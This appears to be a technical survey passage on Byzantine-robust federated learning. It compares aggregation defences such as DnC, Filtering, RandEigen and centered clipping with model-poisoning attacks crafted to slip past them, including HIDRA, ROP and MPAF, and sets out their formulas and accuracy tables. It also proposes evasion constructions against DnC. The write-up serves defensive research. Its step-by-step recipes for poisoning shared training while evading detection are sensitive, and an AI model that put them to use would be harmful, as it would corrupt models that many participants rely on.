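*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum damaged the existing defences it compared more than the other attacks it tested. One of those defences, RFA, takes the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and it could not train a useful model under either attack. FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes on its own clean data, still did better than plain averaging.

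### DISBELIEVE: a direction taken from the loss

Min-Max and Min-Sum choose among three ready-made directions. Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues (2023), in *DISBELIEVE*, instead let the attacker derive one from the model's own errors. The malicious clients pool their data and average their honest models. Starting from this average, they train a model to make the classification loss as large as possible, while keeping its distance from the average within the largest distance between any two of their honest models. All of them send the result. When clients send gradients, the attacker rescales the harmful gradient and uses the smallest such distance as the limit. (As printed, the search for the scale has its two branches swapped and would run towards the largest value allowed.)

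DISBELIEVE tests its attack with ten clients on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Each cell gives the result with no attack, then under LIE, Min-Max and DISBELIEVE.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.70 / 0.65 / 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.52 |
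| Breast tissue | 0.83 / 0.79 / 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.81 / 0.60 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.71 / 0.60 / 0.78 |

Against Krum, DISBELIEVE was at least as strong as Min-Max on every dataset. However, the skin lesion and X-ray tests put Krum at a disadvantage because four of the ten clients were malicious, one more than its guarantee allows. The other two tests had three malicious clients, which is within the guarantee.

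Against trimmed mean, DISBELIEVE was weaker than Min-Max on three of the four datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. Raising the loss as fast as possible may concentrate the change in relatively few parameters. A limit on the distance between whole vectors would allow this, but trimmed mean would remove the extreme values because it trims each parameter separately.

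## Spectral filtering and the attacks fitted to it

When malicious clients all send the same update, they raise the variance of the updates along one direction, while honest updates scatter in many. A server can look for this increased variance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr based their divide-and-conquer (DnC) defence on this idea and published it together with their attacks. DnC borrows from earlier spectral defences against poisoned training data, which look for the direction in which the data vary most.

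### How DnC works

In each round the server does the following:

1. It picks b of the d parameters at random and looks only at those.
2. It subtracts the average of all n shortened updates from each of them.
3. It finds the direction v along which the centred updates vary most.
4. It gives each client the score s(i) = ⟨gᵢ − average, v⟩².
5. It discards the c·m clients with the highest scores, where c is a setting close to 1.
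6. It averages the full updates of the remaining clients.

The server can repeat the first five steps with new samples and keep only the clients that survive every time. In the iid experiments it used a single sample, with b = 10,000 and c = 1.

The noise model from the earlier estimates shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that m identical malicious updates lie at a distance r from the honest average. The malicious updates determine v once

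r > σ√d · √( n / (m(n − m)) )

With ten malicious clients among 50, the limit is 0.35σ√d. Above it, a malicious update scores about 16 times as high as an honest one, and the server drops all ten. Below it, v aligns with the noise in the honest updates, the malicious updates score close to zero, and the server drops ten honest updates. Ten of the remaining 40 updates are then malicious, so the attacker can shift the aggregate by a quarter of the limit, or about 0.09σ√d. The same estimate gave 0.37σ√d for Multi-Krum and 1.27σ√d for Krum.

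The attack is much weaker here when the attacker has only partial knowledge. The average of ten honest updates already differs from the average of the other 40 by 0.35σ√d, so an attacker who starts from its own clients' average is at the limit before adding any perturbation.

### The separation lemma

The theory behind DnC treats updates as random draws from a benign and a malicious distribution, with means μ_B and μ_M. Neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction, and ε stands for the malicious share m/n. The lemma says that if

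‖μ_B − μ_M‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off t separates the two groups along v. Less than a share ε of the benign updates lie farther than t from the overall mean, and less than a share ε of the malicious ones lie nearer. For ε = 0.2 the means must be at least 5.5σ apart.

The lemma is not quite right as stated for ε = 0.2. In one counterexample, the updates have a single parameter, and the malicious mean is 5.5σ above the benign mean. Each update falls 1.73σ below its group's mean with probability ¼ and 0.58σ above it otherwise. A quarter of the benign updates are then 2.83σ from the overall mean, while a quarter of the malicious ones are only 2.65σ from it, so no cut-off on this distance separates the two groups. The proof neglects part of the shift that malicious updates cause in the overall mean. Requiring a larger minimum distance between the group means would repair the lemma, and the problem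 does not arise when updates are normally distributed.

The lemma's other limits matter more in practice. In the lemma, v is computed from the two distributions themselves, but the server has to estimate it from 50 updates with 10,000 parameters each. By the estimate above, the malicious updates determine the server's v only when they are 35σ from the honest average, rather than 5.5σ. The lemma also doesn't cover malicious updates that stay closer. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that those do no harm, but they base this on their experiments.

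### The adaptive attack

The attack used to test DnC against an attacker who knows the defense is the same as the one used on Multi-Krum, except that it searches for the largest γ at which DnC keeps every malicious copy. The attacker knows everything except which parameters the server will sample. Not knowing the sample weakens the attack only slightly when the perturbation affects all parameters, because the perturbation then looks much the same in any large sample.

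The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points on iid data, with 20% malicious clients and an attacker with full knowledge. The last column gives the loss under the strongest attack for whichever earlier rule kept the highest accuracy.

| Task | DnC, strongest other attack | DnC, adaptive attack | Best earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
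| Purchase | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, DnC maintained 61.5% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for Multi-Krum. DnC removed the malicious updates of every attack except the adaptive one, whose updates passed the filter because they stayed close to the average of the honest updates. When the server sampled ten of the 50 clients per round, the adaptive attack reduced accuracy by 3.4 points with AlexNet and 4.1 with VGG11.

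The improvement on MNIST is much smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports that DnC raises the worst-case accuracy from 90.7% to 94.3%, but the 90.7% comes from subtracting AFA's loss from the median's accuracy without an attack, and AFA actually kept 94.0%.

### Two ways around DnC

The adaptive attack is narrower than its name suggests because it gives every malicious client the same update and perturbs the update along one of the three usual directions. DnC has at least two weaknesses that such an attack cannot reveal.

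The first comes from sampling parameters. Suppose the model has a million parameters, and the malicious clients send the honest average with one parameter changed to an enormous value, as in the 2018 attack on Krum. A sample of 10,000 parameters includes that parameter in one round out of 100. In the other 99, the sampled parts of the malicious updates equal the honest average, so the server keeps the updates, and a quarter of the enormous value enters the model. If the parameter is the output bias for one class, the model will assign every input to that class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, honest gradients for this parameter never exceed 1, so they can't undo a large enough error in any reasonable time. The server would need about 460 samples per round to catch the attack with 99% probability, and each extra sample can make it discard more honest updates.

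Using all the parameters would close that gap but leave another, because DnC doesn't recompute the direction after it removes the highest-scoring updates. Suppose that 40 honest clients send updates within about 1 of (0, 0), five malicious clients send (1000, 0), and another five send (100, 50). The average is about (110, 5), and the direction of greatest variance is almost horizontal. Along it, the malicious updates at (1000, 0) score about 792,000, the honest ones about 12,000, and the malicious ones at (100, 50) about 100. The server removes ten updates, the five at (1000, 0) and five honest ones. The rest average about (12.5, 6.3), and the attacker can make this average arbitrarily large by scaling up all the malicious updates. The lemma excludes this case by limiting the variance of the malicious distribution, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit.

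### Non-iid data

On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, the result depends on what the attacker knows. The numbers are again percentage points of accuracy lost, from 86.6% without an attack.

| Attack on DnC | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to an earlier rule | 48.1 | 12.7 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 |
| Adaptive | 78.6 | 10.2 |

When the attacker has full knowledge, Min-Sum, which goes as far from the average as the farthest benign update, reduces the model's accuracy to 7.3%. With trimmed mean, accuracy never fell below 57% in the corresponding tests. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on this dataset don't point in a single direction, so DnC can't reliably recognise the malicious ones. In terms of the estimate above, differences between writers probably increase the honest variance along a few shared directions,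 so malicious updates can go farther before v turns towards them.

When the attacker had only partial knowledge, DnC kept at least 73.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for trimmed mean, the best earlier rule. The attacker's poor estimate of the honest average probably makes the attack easier to detect, as it does in the ideal case. But when the server applied resampling, a technique meant to make non-iid updates more alike, before DnC, the largest loss under partial knowledge rose from 12.7 to 79.1 points. Resampling increases the number of malicious contributions that the server processes.

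### Rules with dimension-free guarantees

Some filters from robust statistics recompute the direction of greatest variance after every removal, which would expose the decoys in the example above. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) compares these filters with older rules by their worst-case error, where error is the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. In the table, which omits constants and logarithms, λ is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction.

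| Rule | Worst-case error | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | √(εd) · √λ | nd |
| Filtering | √ε · √λ | εnd³ |
| No-Regret | √ε · √λ | (n + d³)d |
| Sum of squares | √ε · √λ | Polynomial in n and d |
| Tukey median | √ε · √λ | NP-hard in d |

Filtering computes the largest variance of the received updates along any direction and compares it with a threshold ξ = kλ, where k is between about 4.5 and 9. If the variance is below ξ, the server averages the updates. Otherwise it gives less weight to updates that lie far out along that direction and repeats the check, up to 2m times. No-Regret works the same way but uses a different rule to change the weights. The server needs an estimate of λ, for instance from clean data.

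The guarantee holds because two sets of updates that share all but a fraction ε of their members must have similar averages if neither set varies much in any direction. Trimmed mean only limits the error in each parameter separately, and these errors add up across parameters. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) applies the same idea to the theory of training. It measures the disagreement between honest clients by its largest value in any one direction instead of its total, which can improve the error bound by a factor of √d.

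The obstacle is the time it takes to find the direction. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the standard exact computation takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A single step of a single round would take about 47 days for a small network of 300,000 parameters. Practical versions therefore cut each update into blocks of 1,000 parameters, filter each block separately and join the results.

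### HIDRA: a small error in every block

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues, HIDRA, places the malicious updates just inside the variance threshold of each block. If ḡ is the honest average in a block, all malicious clients send

u = ḡ − γ · ḡ/‖ḡ‖

with γ = √( (ξ − λ) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²) )

The attack direction is the inverse unit vector, which pushes the aggregate towards zero and possibly past it. The attacker doesn't need to search for γ because it can compute the largest value that keeps the variance below ξ. With 20% malicious clients and ξ = 4.5λ, the malicious updates lie about 4.5√λ from the honest average, and the aggregate moves by 0.9√λ. The filter removes nothing because the variance stays below its threshold.

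This is the most damage HIDRA can do in one round against a filter that processes whole updates. When the filter works in blocks, the attacker can cause the same error in every block. Errors in different blocks are perpendicular, so C equal errors combine to √C times the error in one. For a network with 320,000 parameters, split into 320 blocks, the total error is about 18 times the error in one block. In general, the total error grows with √(εd), as it does for the median and trimmed mean.

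The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with iid data. In a training round chosen for measurement, the error matched the theory almost exactly. The losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Parameters | Filtering, full knowledge | Filtering, partial knowledge | No-Regret, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
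| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 | Too slow to run |

The Krum version of directed deviation and inner product manipulation lowered accuracy by less than five points in the same setting. With only 5% malicious clients, HIDRA still lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points. However, HIDRA is not stealthy. According to the HIDRA paper, a defence designed for the attack could recognise it because all the malicious updates are in the same place.

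### How much do the blocks matter?

Choudhary and colleagues call the computing bottleneck fundamental and prove that, for certain inputs, a rule with a dimension-free guarantee can't be much faster than finding the direction of greatest variance. But finding this direction takes little computation when there are few clients. The server can compute the inner product of every pair of centred updates, which gives an n × n matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as the d × d covariance matrix, up to a common scale factor. For n = 100 clients and d = 320,000 parameters, this takes about 3.2 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. The paper itself gives a running time of about n²d for approximate methods. With 100 clients, it was therefore unnecessary to cut the updates into blocks or, in DnC, to sample parameters.

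The dimension-free guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because λ may depend on d. A hundred updates can differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, however many parameters they have, so λ is at least 1/99 of their total variance. If every parameter has independent noise, both the total variance and λ grow in proportion to d.

If the server sets each block's threshold from the honest variance in that block, working in blocks can increase HIDRA's error by at most a factor of about ten for 100 clients. With equal, independent noise, the increase is only about 30%. The experiments instead used one constant threshold for all blocks, based on the largest variance in any of them, which lets the attacker deviate further in blocks where honest updates vary less. This loose threshold may therefore account for much of the damage.

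### RandEigen, a filter without a threshold

The direct reply came from a group that included two of HIDRA's authors. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, propose RandEigen, which changes Filtering in two ways:

- It replaces each update with a much shorter list of random combinations of its parameters, about 1,250 for a network of 260,000. This roughly preserves distances, so the server can look for the direction of greatest variance without blocks.
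- It has no variance threshold. In each pass, it removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to how far out they lie along the direction, and normally stops when the largest variance no longer changes.

The table gives accuracy without an attack and under HIDRA with 20% malicious clients. The third task is classifying the sentiment of sentences with BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters.

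| Task | RandEigen | Filtering | No-Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% / 93.4% | 93.0% / 9.8% | 93.5% / 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% / 76.8% | 81.1% / 10.1% | 81.0% / 10.5% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 92.5% / 92.7% | 92.9% / 43.7% | 93.7% / 47.1% |

On the image tasks, RandEigen took about two seconds per step, compared with 36 to 40 for the other two under HIDRA. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) has since used RandEigen as the state of the art. Random projection can also speed up distance-based rules, as *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes, but a faster Krum would still accept roughly the same malicious updates.

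These results show that RandEigen stops HIDRA, but HIDRA was designed for fixed thresholds and blocks, which RandEigen does not use. Lee and colleagues' threat model allows a fully adaptive attacker, but they ran HIDRA as in the earlier work and did not test an attack fitted to the new stopping rule.

RandEigen's theorem assumes that fewer than one client in 12 is malicious, and at that share it allows an expected error of up to 116√λ. The bound gets looser as the share falls, reaching 188√λ at 5%. For a network of 260,000 parameters, √d is only about 512, so the proven advantage over the older rules is modest at best. RandEigen also has a safeguard that stops the filter once no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain. At the 20% malicious share used in the experiments, this threshold is zero, so the safeguard has no effect.

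Other recent work tests attackers who know that the server uses a spectral rule, though a different one. Tripathi and colleagues describe DnC as accepting updates that lie in a subspace typical of benign clients, and their "adaptive-steer" attack projects malicious updates into that subspace. The 2021 version of DnC instead removes the updates that extend farthest along the strongest direction, so adaptive-steer does not test it. SpectralKrum, the defence that Tripathi and colleagues propose, runs Krum inside a learned subspace and rejects updates with too large a component outside it. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, it was competitive against adaptive-steer but did not consistently beat simpler rules against relabelled data or an attack they call Min-Max. That attack subtracts a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread from their average, which makes it closer to LIE. Tripathi and colleagues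 concede that an attacker could imitate both the benign subspace and the usual size of the component outside it.

LIE-style attacks are also the obvious next test for RandEigen. Lee and colleagues point out that limiting the error in each step does not rule out attacks that bias each step only slightly but succeed over a training run. They leave such attacks to future work, and their experiments include neither LIE nor Min-Sum.

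## Defences that use past rounds, and the attacks on them

LIE, which the tests of RandEigen left out, depends on small shifts adding up over many rounds. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*. On CIFAR-10, LIE's perturbations in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the attack pushed in almost the same direction each round. When they reversed the perturbation's sign every other round, a model trained with trimmed mean converged normally, although the malicious updates were no closer to the honest average than before.

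A server that evaluates each round's updates in isolation can't distinguish a bias that recurs across rounds from a temporary one. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that every such server has this problem and proposed two remedies that use earlier rounds.

### Why a rule without memory fails

The theorem covers any method whose result stays the same when clients swap updates within a round, including Krum, trimmed mean, the median and Bulyan. The proof constructs two training problems that a server using such a method cannot tell apart. Here is a version with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and a single parameter x.

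- In the first problem everyone is honest. A client's gradient is x − 4.47 with probability 5% and x otherwise, so the average gradient is x − 0.22 and the best value of x is 0.22.
- In the second problem an honest client's gradient is always x, and the best value is 0. In each round the attacker draws a random number from the distribution that governs the rare gradients in the first problem, and has that many malicious clients send x − 4.47.

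The server receives the same collection of numbers in both problems, about five of them low in a typical round, so it will settle on the same x in both and be wrong in at least one. A server that kept records of what each client sent could tell the problems apart. After 100 rounds, more than 99% of clients in the first problem will have sent the rare gradient at least once, while 70 clients in the second will never send it.

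In general, the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

(m/n) · V/μ

where V is the variance of one honest gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + ln t) malicious clients for a run of t rounds. Thirty are enough for about 660 rounds, but the five malicious clients among 25 in the paper's LIE experiment satisfy the condition for only one round. This is less of a gap than it seems, because the condition is cautious. By a direct calculation, the same construction works over 6,250 rounds with five malicious clients if the rare gradient has a probability just under 3%.

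The theorem gives a lower bound on the error for a given loss function, which is a weaker result than the divergence described in the abstract. Larger batches lower this bound because they reduce V. The proof also relies on rare, one-sided noise, so it shows that a memoryless rule can fail on some problem but does not predict how much LIE will reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Momentum: a smaller crowd to hide in

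With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

hᵢ ← βhᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

The gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the average is the sum of the squared weights times the variance of one gradient, which works out to a fraction (1 − β)/(1 + β) of it. For β = 0.9 this is 1/19, so the standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ. For β = 0.99 it falls to 0.07σ. (Karimireddy and colleagues use the rougher factor 1 − β for the variance.)

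LIE measures its shift in standard deviations of what honest clients send, so at β = 0.9 the shift shrinks to less than a quarter of its former size. The average gradient keeps its length while the model moves slowly, so a parameter becomes about 4.4 times as hard to reverse. The condition in Krum's theorem becomes easier to satisfy by the same factor. With ten malicious clients among 50, the true gradient has to be 4.5 times as long as σ√d instead of 19.6 times.

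Momentum has two limits. The gradients it averages have a mean age of nine rounds at β = 0.9 and 99 rounds at β = 0.99, so they may be out of date because the model has since changed. Averaging over time also reduces only the noise from random batches. If two clients' gradients differ because their data differ, the difference will remain even after 1,000 rounds.

### Clipping around the last aggregate

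The second remedy, centered clipping, uses the last round's aggregate v as a reference point. The server measures how far each client's momentum lies from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ, and averages the results:

F = v + (1/n) · Σ (hᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖hᵢ − v‖)

Suppose v = 1 and τ = 0.5, and five clients send 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 and −100. The last value differs from v by −101, which the server clips to −0.5. The server then adds the average difference to v and returns 0.94, close to the honest average of 1.05. Together, m malicious clients out of n can contribute at most mτ/n to the step away from v, however large their updates are.

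Clipping also keeps honest clients in the average when their updates are unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit had half as many images as the one before, with 16 clients and no attacker. With Krum, the median or the geometric median (RFA), the model learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data. Centered clipping and trimmed mean did not have this problem.

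They then trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which five were malicious under LIE and 11 under inner product manipulation. LIE greatly reduced accuracy under every rule, including centered clipping, when training did not use momentum. With momentum, centered clipping came very close to the accuracy of training without an attacker under both attacks.

These results appear only as curves, but Özfatura and colleagues later reported numbers from a similar experiment. The table shows their test accuracy on iid CIFAR-10 with five malicious clients among 25. Each cell lists the accuracy without momentum, then with β = 0.9 and β = 0.99.

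| Rule | LIE | Inner product manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% / 71.8% / 82.9% | 85.0% / 85.4% / 83.9% |
| Geometric median | 31.9% / 32.3% / 72.3% | 58.6% / 66.4% / 67.9% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 40.7% / 72.2% / 80.1% | 64.9% / 72.0% / 74.6% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 36.9% / 80.1% / 84.6% | 68.3% / 86.3% / 85.8% |

For comparison, centered clipping with τ = 1 reached about 87% when the only attack was a single client relabeling its data. Momentum provides most of the protection against LIE. Without it, centered clipping did worse than trimmed mean, and with β = 0.99 the two were less than two points apart.

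### An attack that starts from the clipping centre

Centered clipping works well against LIE partly because LIE starts from the current honest average. The server measures from the last aggregate, so when it shortens a malicious update, part of what remains is honest movement from v towards that average. An attacker can avoid this waste by starting from v itself. Özfatura and colleagues built such an attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). In its default form, the attacker does the following in each round:

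1. It recovers v by dividing the change between the last two global models by the learning rate.
2. It computes a target vector, 0.9v + 0.1h̄, where h̄ is the average honest momentum.
3. It takes a vector of ones, removes the component along the target, and scales the rest to length 1. The result is the direction p, at a right angle to the target.
4. Every malicious client sends v + zp, with z = 1.

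With τ = 1, the difference from v consists entirely of the attack and is exactly as long as the server allows. With τ = 0.1, the server shortens the difference to a tenth of its length but does not change its direction. The direction also changes little between rounds, because it always starts from the same vector of ones and momentum keeps the target from changing much.

| Rule | ROP, iid data | ROP, non-iid data |
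|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 60.7% / 61.9% / 65.9% | 57.6% / 53.9% / 49.3% |
| Geometric median | 37.8% / 43.3% / 52.6% | 28.6% / 34.4% / 32.5% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 20.3% / 39.8% / 64.8% | 21.8% / 23.2% / 18.2% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 22.8% / 46.2% / 48.9% | 19.6% / 23.6% / 26.4% |

The cells have the same layout as before. The accuracy of centered clipping with τ = 1 and β = 0.99 falls from 84.6% under LIE to 48.9% under ROP, and plain trimmed mean withstands ROP better than centered clipping, the newer rule, in every column. On non-iid data, centered clipping with τ = 0.1 and momentum failed to converge even without an attacker. The damage depends on the task. On non-iid MNIST, centered clipping with τ = 1 and momentum stayed above 95%, while on CIFAR-100, accuracy at β = 0.99 was 19.2% under ROP and 59.0% under LIE.

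A rough estimate explains the effect of τ. If the attack always points the same way and the honest momenta lie at a typical distance D from v, the aggregate drifts until the honest clients' pull balances the attack. This happens at a distance of about

m/(n − m) · max(τ, D)

from the honest average, or a quarter of the larger of τ and D in these tests. When D is larger than τ, the server shortens honest differences too, and the radius cancels out. This fits the results without momentum, where the two radii gave nearly the same accuracy. Strong momentum makes D small, and then a wide radius gives the attacker room that honest clients don't need. At β = 0.99 the model was almost 16 points more accurate with τ = 0.1 than with τ = 1.

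Karimireddy and colleagues had recommended shrinking τ in proportion to 1 − β for this form of momentum, but Özfatura and colleagues used the same two radii throughout. Scaling τ = 1 at β = 0.9 as recommended gives τ = 0.1 at β = 0.99, where accuracy under ROP is 64.8%. That loss is still serious, but it is about half the loss at τ = 1. The comparison with LIE also favours ROP, because LIE's formula gives a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations for five malicious clients among 25. A tuned LIE would probably have done more damage.

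With τ = 1 and β = 0.9, starting the malicious updates from v instead of the honest average reduced accuracy from 64% to 46%. Özfatura and colleagues also varied the angle between the perturbation and the target. Accuracy was 68% at 45 degrees, 46% at 90, 40% at 120 and 68% at 180, where the perturbation points directly opposite the target. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the honest majority easily outweighs a direct reversal, but honest updates don't counteract a sideways push until the model has already drifted.

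A sideways push from v is also hard to recognise by its direction. In the same setting, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 to the last aggregate, compared with only 0.07 for the honest average. The attacker also doesn't need to see honest updates. When it used v alone as the target, accuracy was 40%.

### Moving the centre

Özfatura and colleagues' own defence, sequential centered clipping, makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts the clients by their similarity to the last aggregate and divides the sorted list into groups. It forms each bucket by drawing one client at random from each group, then averages the updates in each bucket. It clips the first bucket's average around v, uses the result as the centre for the second bucket, and so on through the remaining buckets. Malicious clients that send the same update should fall into the same group and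 so end up in different buckets.

With buckets of three and β = 0.9, the defence brought CIFAR-10 accuracy close to its level without an attack. Özfatura and colleagues claim that the defence is completely robust against ROP, but they concede that LIE updates can fall into several groups, which puts more than one malicious client into some buckets.

A cruder attack, in which malicious clients send enormous updates, looks more dangerous. Plain centered clipping limits five malicious clients among 25 to a combined push of 0.2τ per round. In the sequential version, each bucket in turn can move the centre by up to τ. An enormous update would dominate the average of any bucket it is in, and because the server spreads similar clients across buckets, five malicious clients could dominate five of the nine buckets. The attacks in the main experiments all send updates of ordinary size, so the good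 results don't rule out this attack.

### One framework for several later defences

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, fitted attacks to five defences:

- FLAME shortens long updates to the median length, then clusters the updates by direction and keeps the largest cluster.
- MDAM combines client momentum with a rule that averages the n − m momenta whose largest mutual distance is smallest.
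- FLDetector predicts each client's update from its previous one and the model's movement, and removes clients whose updates keep missing the prediction.
- CC shortens every update longer than τ.
- CC-B averages updates in random buckets before doing the same.

The framework adapts the 2021 search for γ by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr to the filtering or clipping step of each defence.

Only the attacks on CC and CC-B are untargeted. Against CC, the attacker picks one honest update g that it knows and sends

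u = g − γ · sign(g)

with the largest γ for which ‖u‖ ≤ τ. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic equation in γ, with the solution

γ = ( ‖g‖₁ + √( ‖g‖₁² + d(τ² − ‖g‖²) ) ) / d

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. For g = (0.3, −0.4) and τ = 1, γ is 1.06 and the attacker sends (−0.76, 0.66), which has length 1 and reverses both parameters. Yang and colleagues use a halving search instead, which they found slightly faster.

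An attacker who doesn't know τ can choose a high guess, because the server shortens an update that is too long to τ and preserves its direction. The next table gives accuracy when the true τ is 10 and the attacker sees no honest updates except its own. The four numbers in each cell are for 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | τ known | τ guessed as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
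| Fashion-MNIST, CC | 84% | 75 / 69 / 62 / 47% | 74 / 70 / 48 / 9% |
| CIFAR-10, CC | 66% | 60 / 48 / 14 / 10% | 10 / 21 / 10 / 11% |
| FEMNIST, CC-B | 92% | 87 / 9 / 12 / 13% | 9 / 9 / 11 / 9% |

With 10% malicious clients and a known radius, the losses are 22, 52 and 80 points. Guessing the radius wrong often does more damage than knowing it, which is odd because the server shortens both updates to the same length. The difference makes sense only if honest updates are about as long as τ, in which case g takes up much of the length allowed for u.

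A smaller radius limited the attack's damage on datasets where the model could still learn. With τ = 0.1 and 20% malicious clients, an attacker who knew the radius lowered accuracy by two percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and five on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the model reached only 12% accuracy with this radius, even without an attack.

These tests don't apply to centered clipping (CC) as Karimireddy and colleagues proposed it, although Yang and colleagues present their version as that defence. It measures an update's length from zero instead of from the last aggregate, and its clients don't use momentum. The results show that limiting the length of updates is weak protection by itself. ROP is the attack that tests the original design.

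The paper reports that an untargeted attack based on the 2021 method failed completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector, but it gives no figures. It defeats these defences with backdoors instead. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, the backdoor worked on about 80% of inputs containing the trigger, without reducing ordinary accuracy. The untargeted attacks in this study therefore did not break MDAM or FLDetector, which both use past rounds.

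### Which guarantees survive

Under ROP, malicious clients can still contribute at most mτ/n to one step away from v, because this limit follows directly from the clipping formula. ROP reaches the limit in every round and always pushes in much the same direction.

The convergence theorem for momentum also still holds, although its guarantee is weaker than one might hope. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the average squared gradient shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds if β moves closer to 1 as T grows. For centered clipping, the theorem requires a malicious share of at most 10%, iid data and a bound on the noise. Most of the ROP tests use a larger malicious share, and many use non-iid data.

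The tests with two malicious clients among 25 stay within the share that the theorem permits. On iid CIFAR-10 with τ = 1 and β = 0.9, ROP lowered accuracy to 80.0%, compared with 87.5% under LIE. This result is consistent with the theorem because the theorem's constants, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten, are very large. With 8% of clients malicious, the bound on the average squared gradient falls below the variance of a single gradient only after more than 75 million rounds, and the experiment lasted 6,250. Özfatura and colleagues conclude from the training loss that ROP leads models to saddle points, an outcome the theorem allows.

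The guarantee for a single clipping step also requires v to start about as close to the honest average as honest updates are to one another. By the drift estimate above, ROP can push v further away than that when τ is several times the honest spread. The analysis also assumes that v is independent of the honest updates. This isn't true in practice even without an attacker, because with β = 0.9 each honest momentum consists mostly of the previous round's momentum, from which the server computed v.

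Both remedies also depend on the same clients being malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attacker can control a different set of clients in every round, the lower bound for memoryless rules applies to all methods. They suggest registering participants in advance, which prevents clients from changing names but does not stop an attacker from compromising new devices. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies this switching case and notes that, with long memory, a client that has become honest again may still send updates that reflect its earlier misbehaviour. Long memory is even harder to use in cross-device learning, because a phone that reports once in 100 rounds needs about 1,000 rounds to collect the ten or so gradients that dominate its momentum at β = 0.9.

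## Attacks that see no benign updates

Even the partial-knowledge versions of the earlier attacks need real training data on the malicious clients and a way for those clients to share their results. Yueqi Xie, Minghong Fang and Neil Gong object in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that this usually means compromising many genuine devices. *XFED* adds the burden of coordinating them. In a system with a million clients, an attacker who controls a fifth of them must coordinate 200,000 devices, and firewalls may notice the traffic between those devices and the attacker's server.

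Every client does receive the global model, however, and a series of attacks since 2022 has relied mainly on that.

### Two forerunners

MPAF, which Cao and Gong published in 2022, uses fake clients that hold no data. The attacker picks a random, inaccurate model w′, and in each round every fake client sends

u = λ(w′ − w)

where w is the current global model and λ is typically a million. In later tests on CIFAR-10 by Xie, Fang and Gong, MPAF raised the error under trimmed mean from 35% to 68%, while directed deviation reached only 50% with sight of every honest update. Against Multi-Krum, MPAF had no effect, because updates of that size are easy to reject.

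FMPA (2023) uses past global models to predict what the next one would be without an attack. The attacker then alters the predicted model so that it classifies badly but stays close to the prediction. This gives an attacker without data an estimate of the benign average. However, the estimate depends on the past global models, which reflect the attack as well as honest training once the attack starts to work.

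### Keeping the same direction in every round

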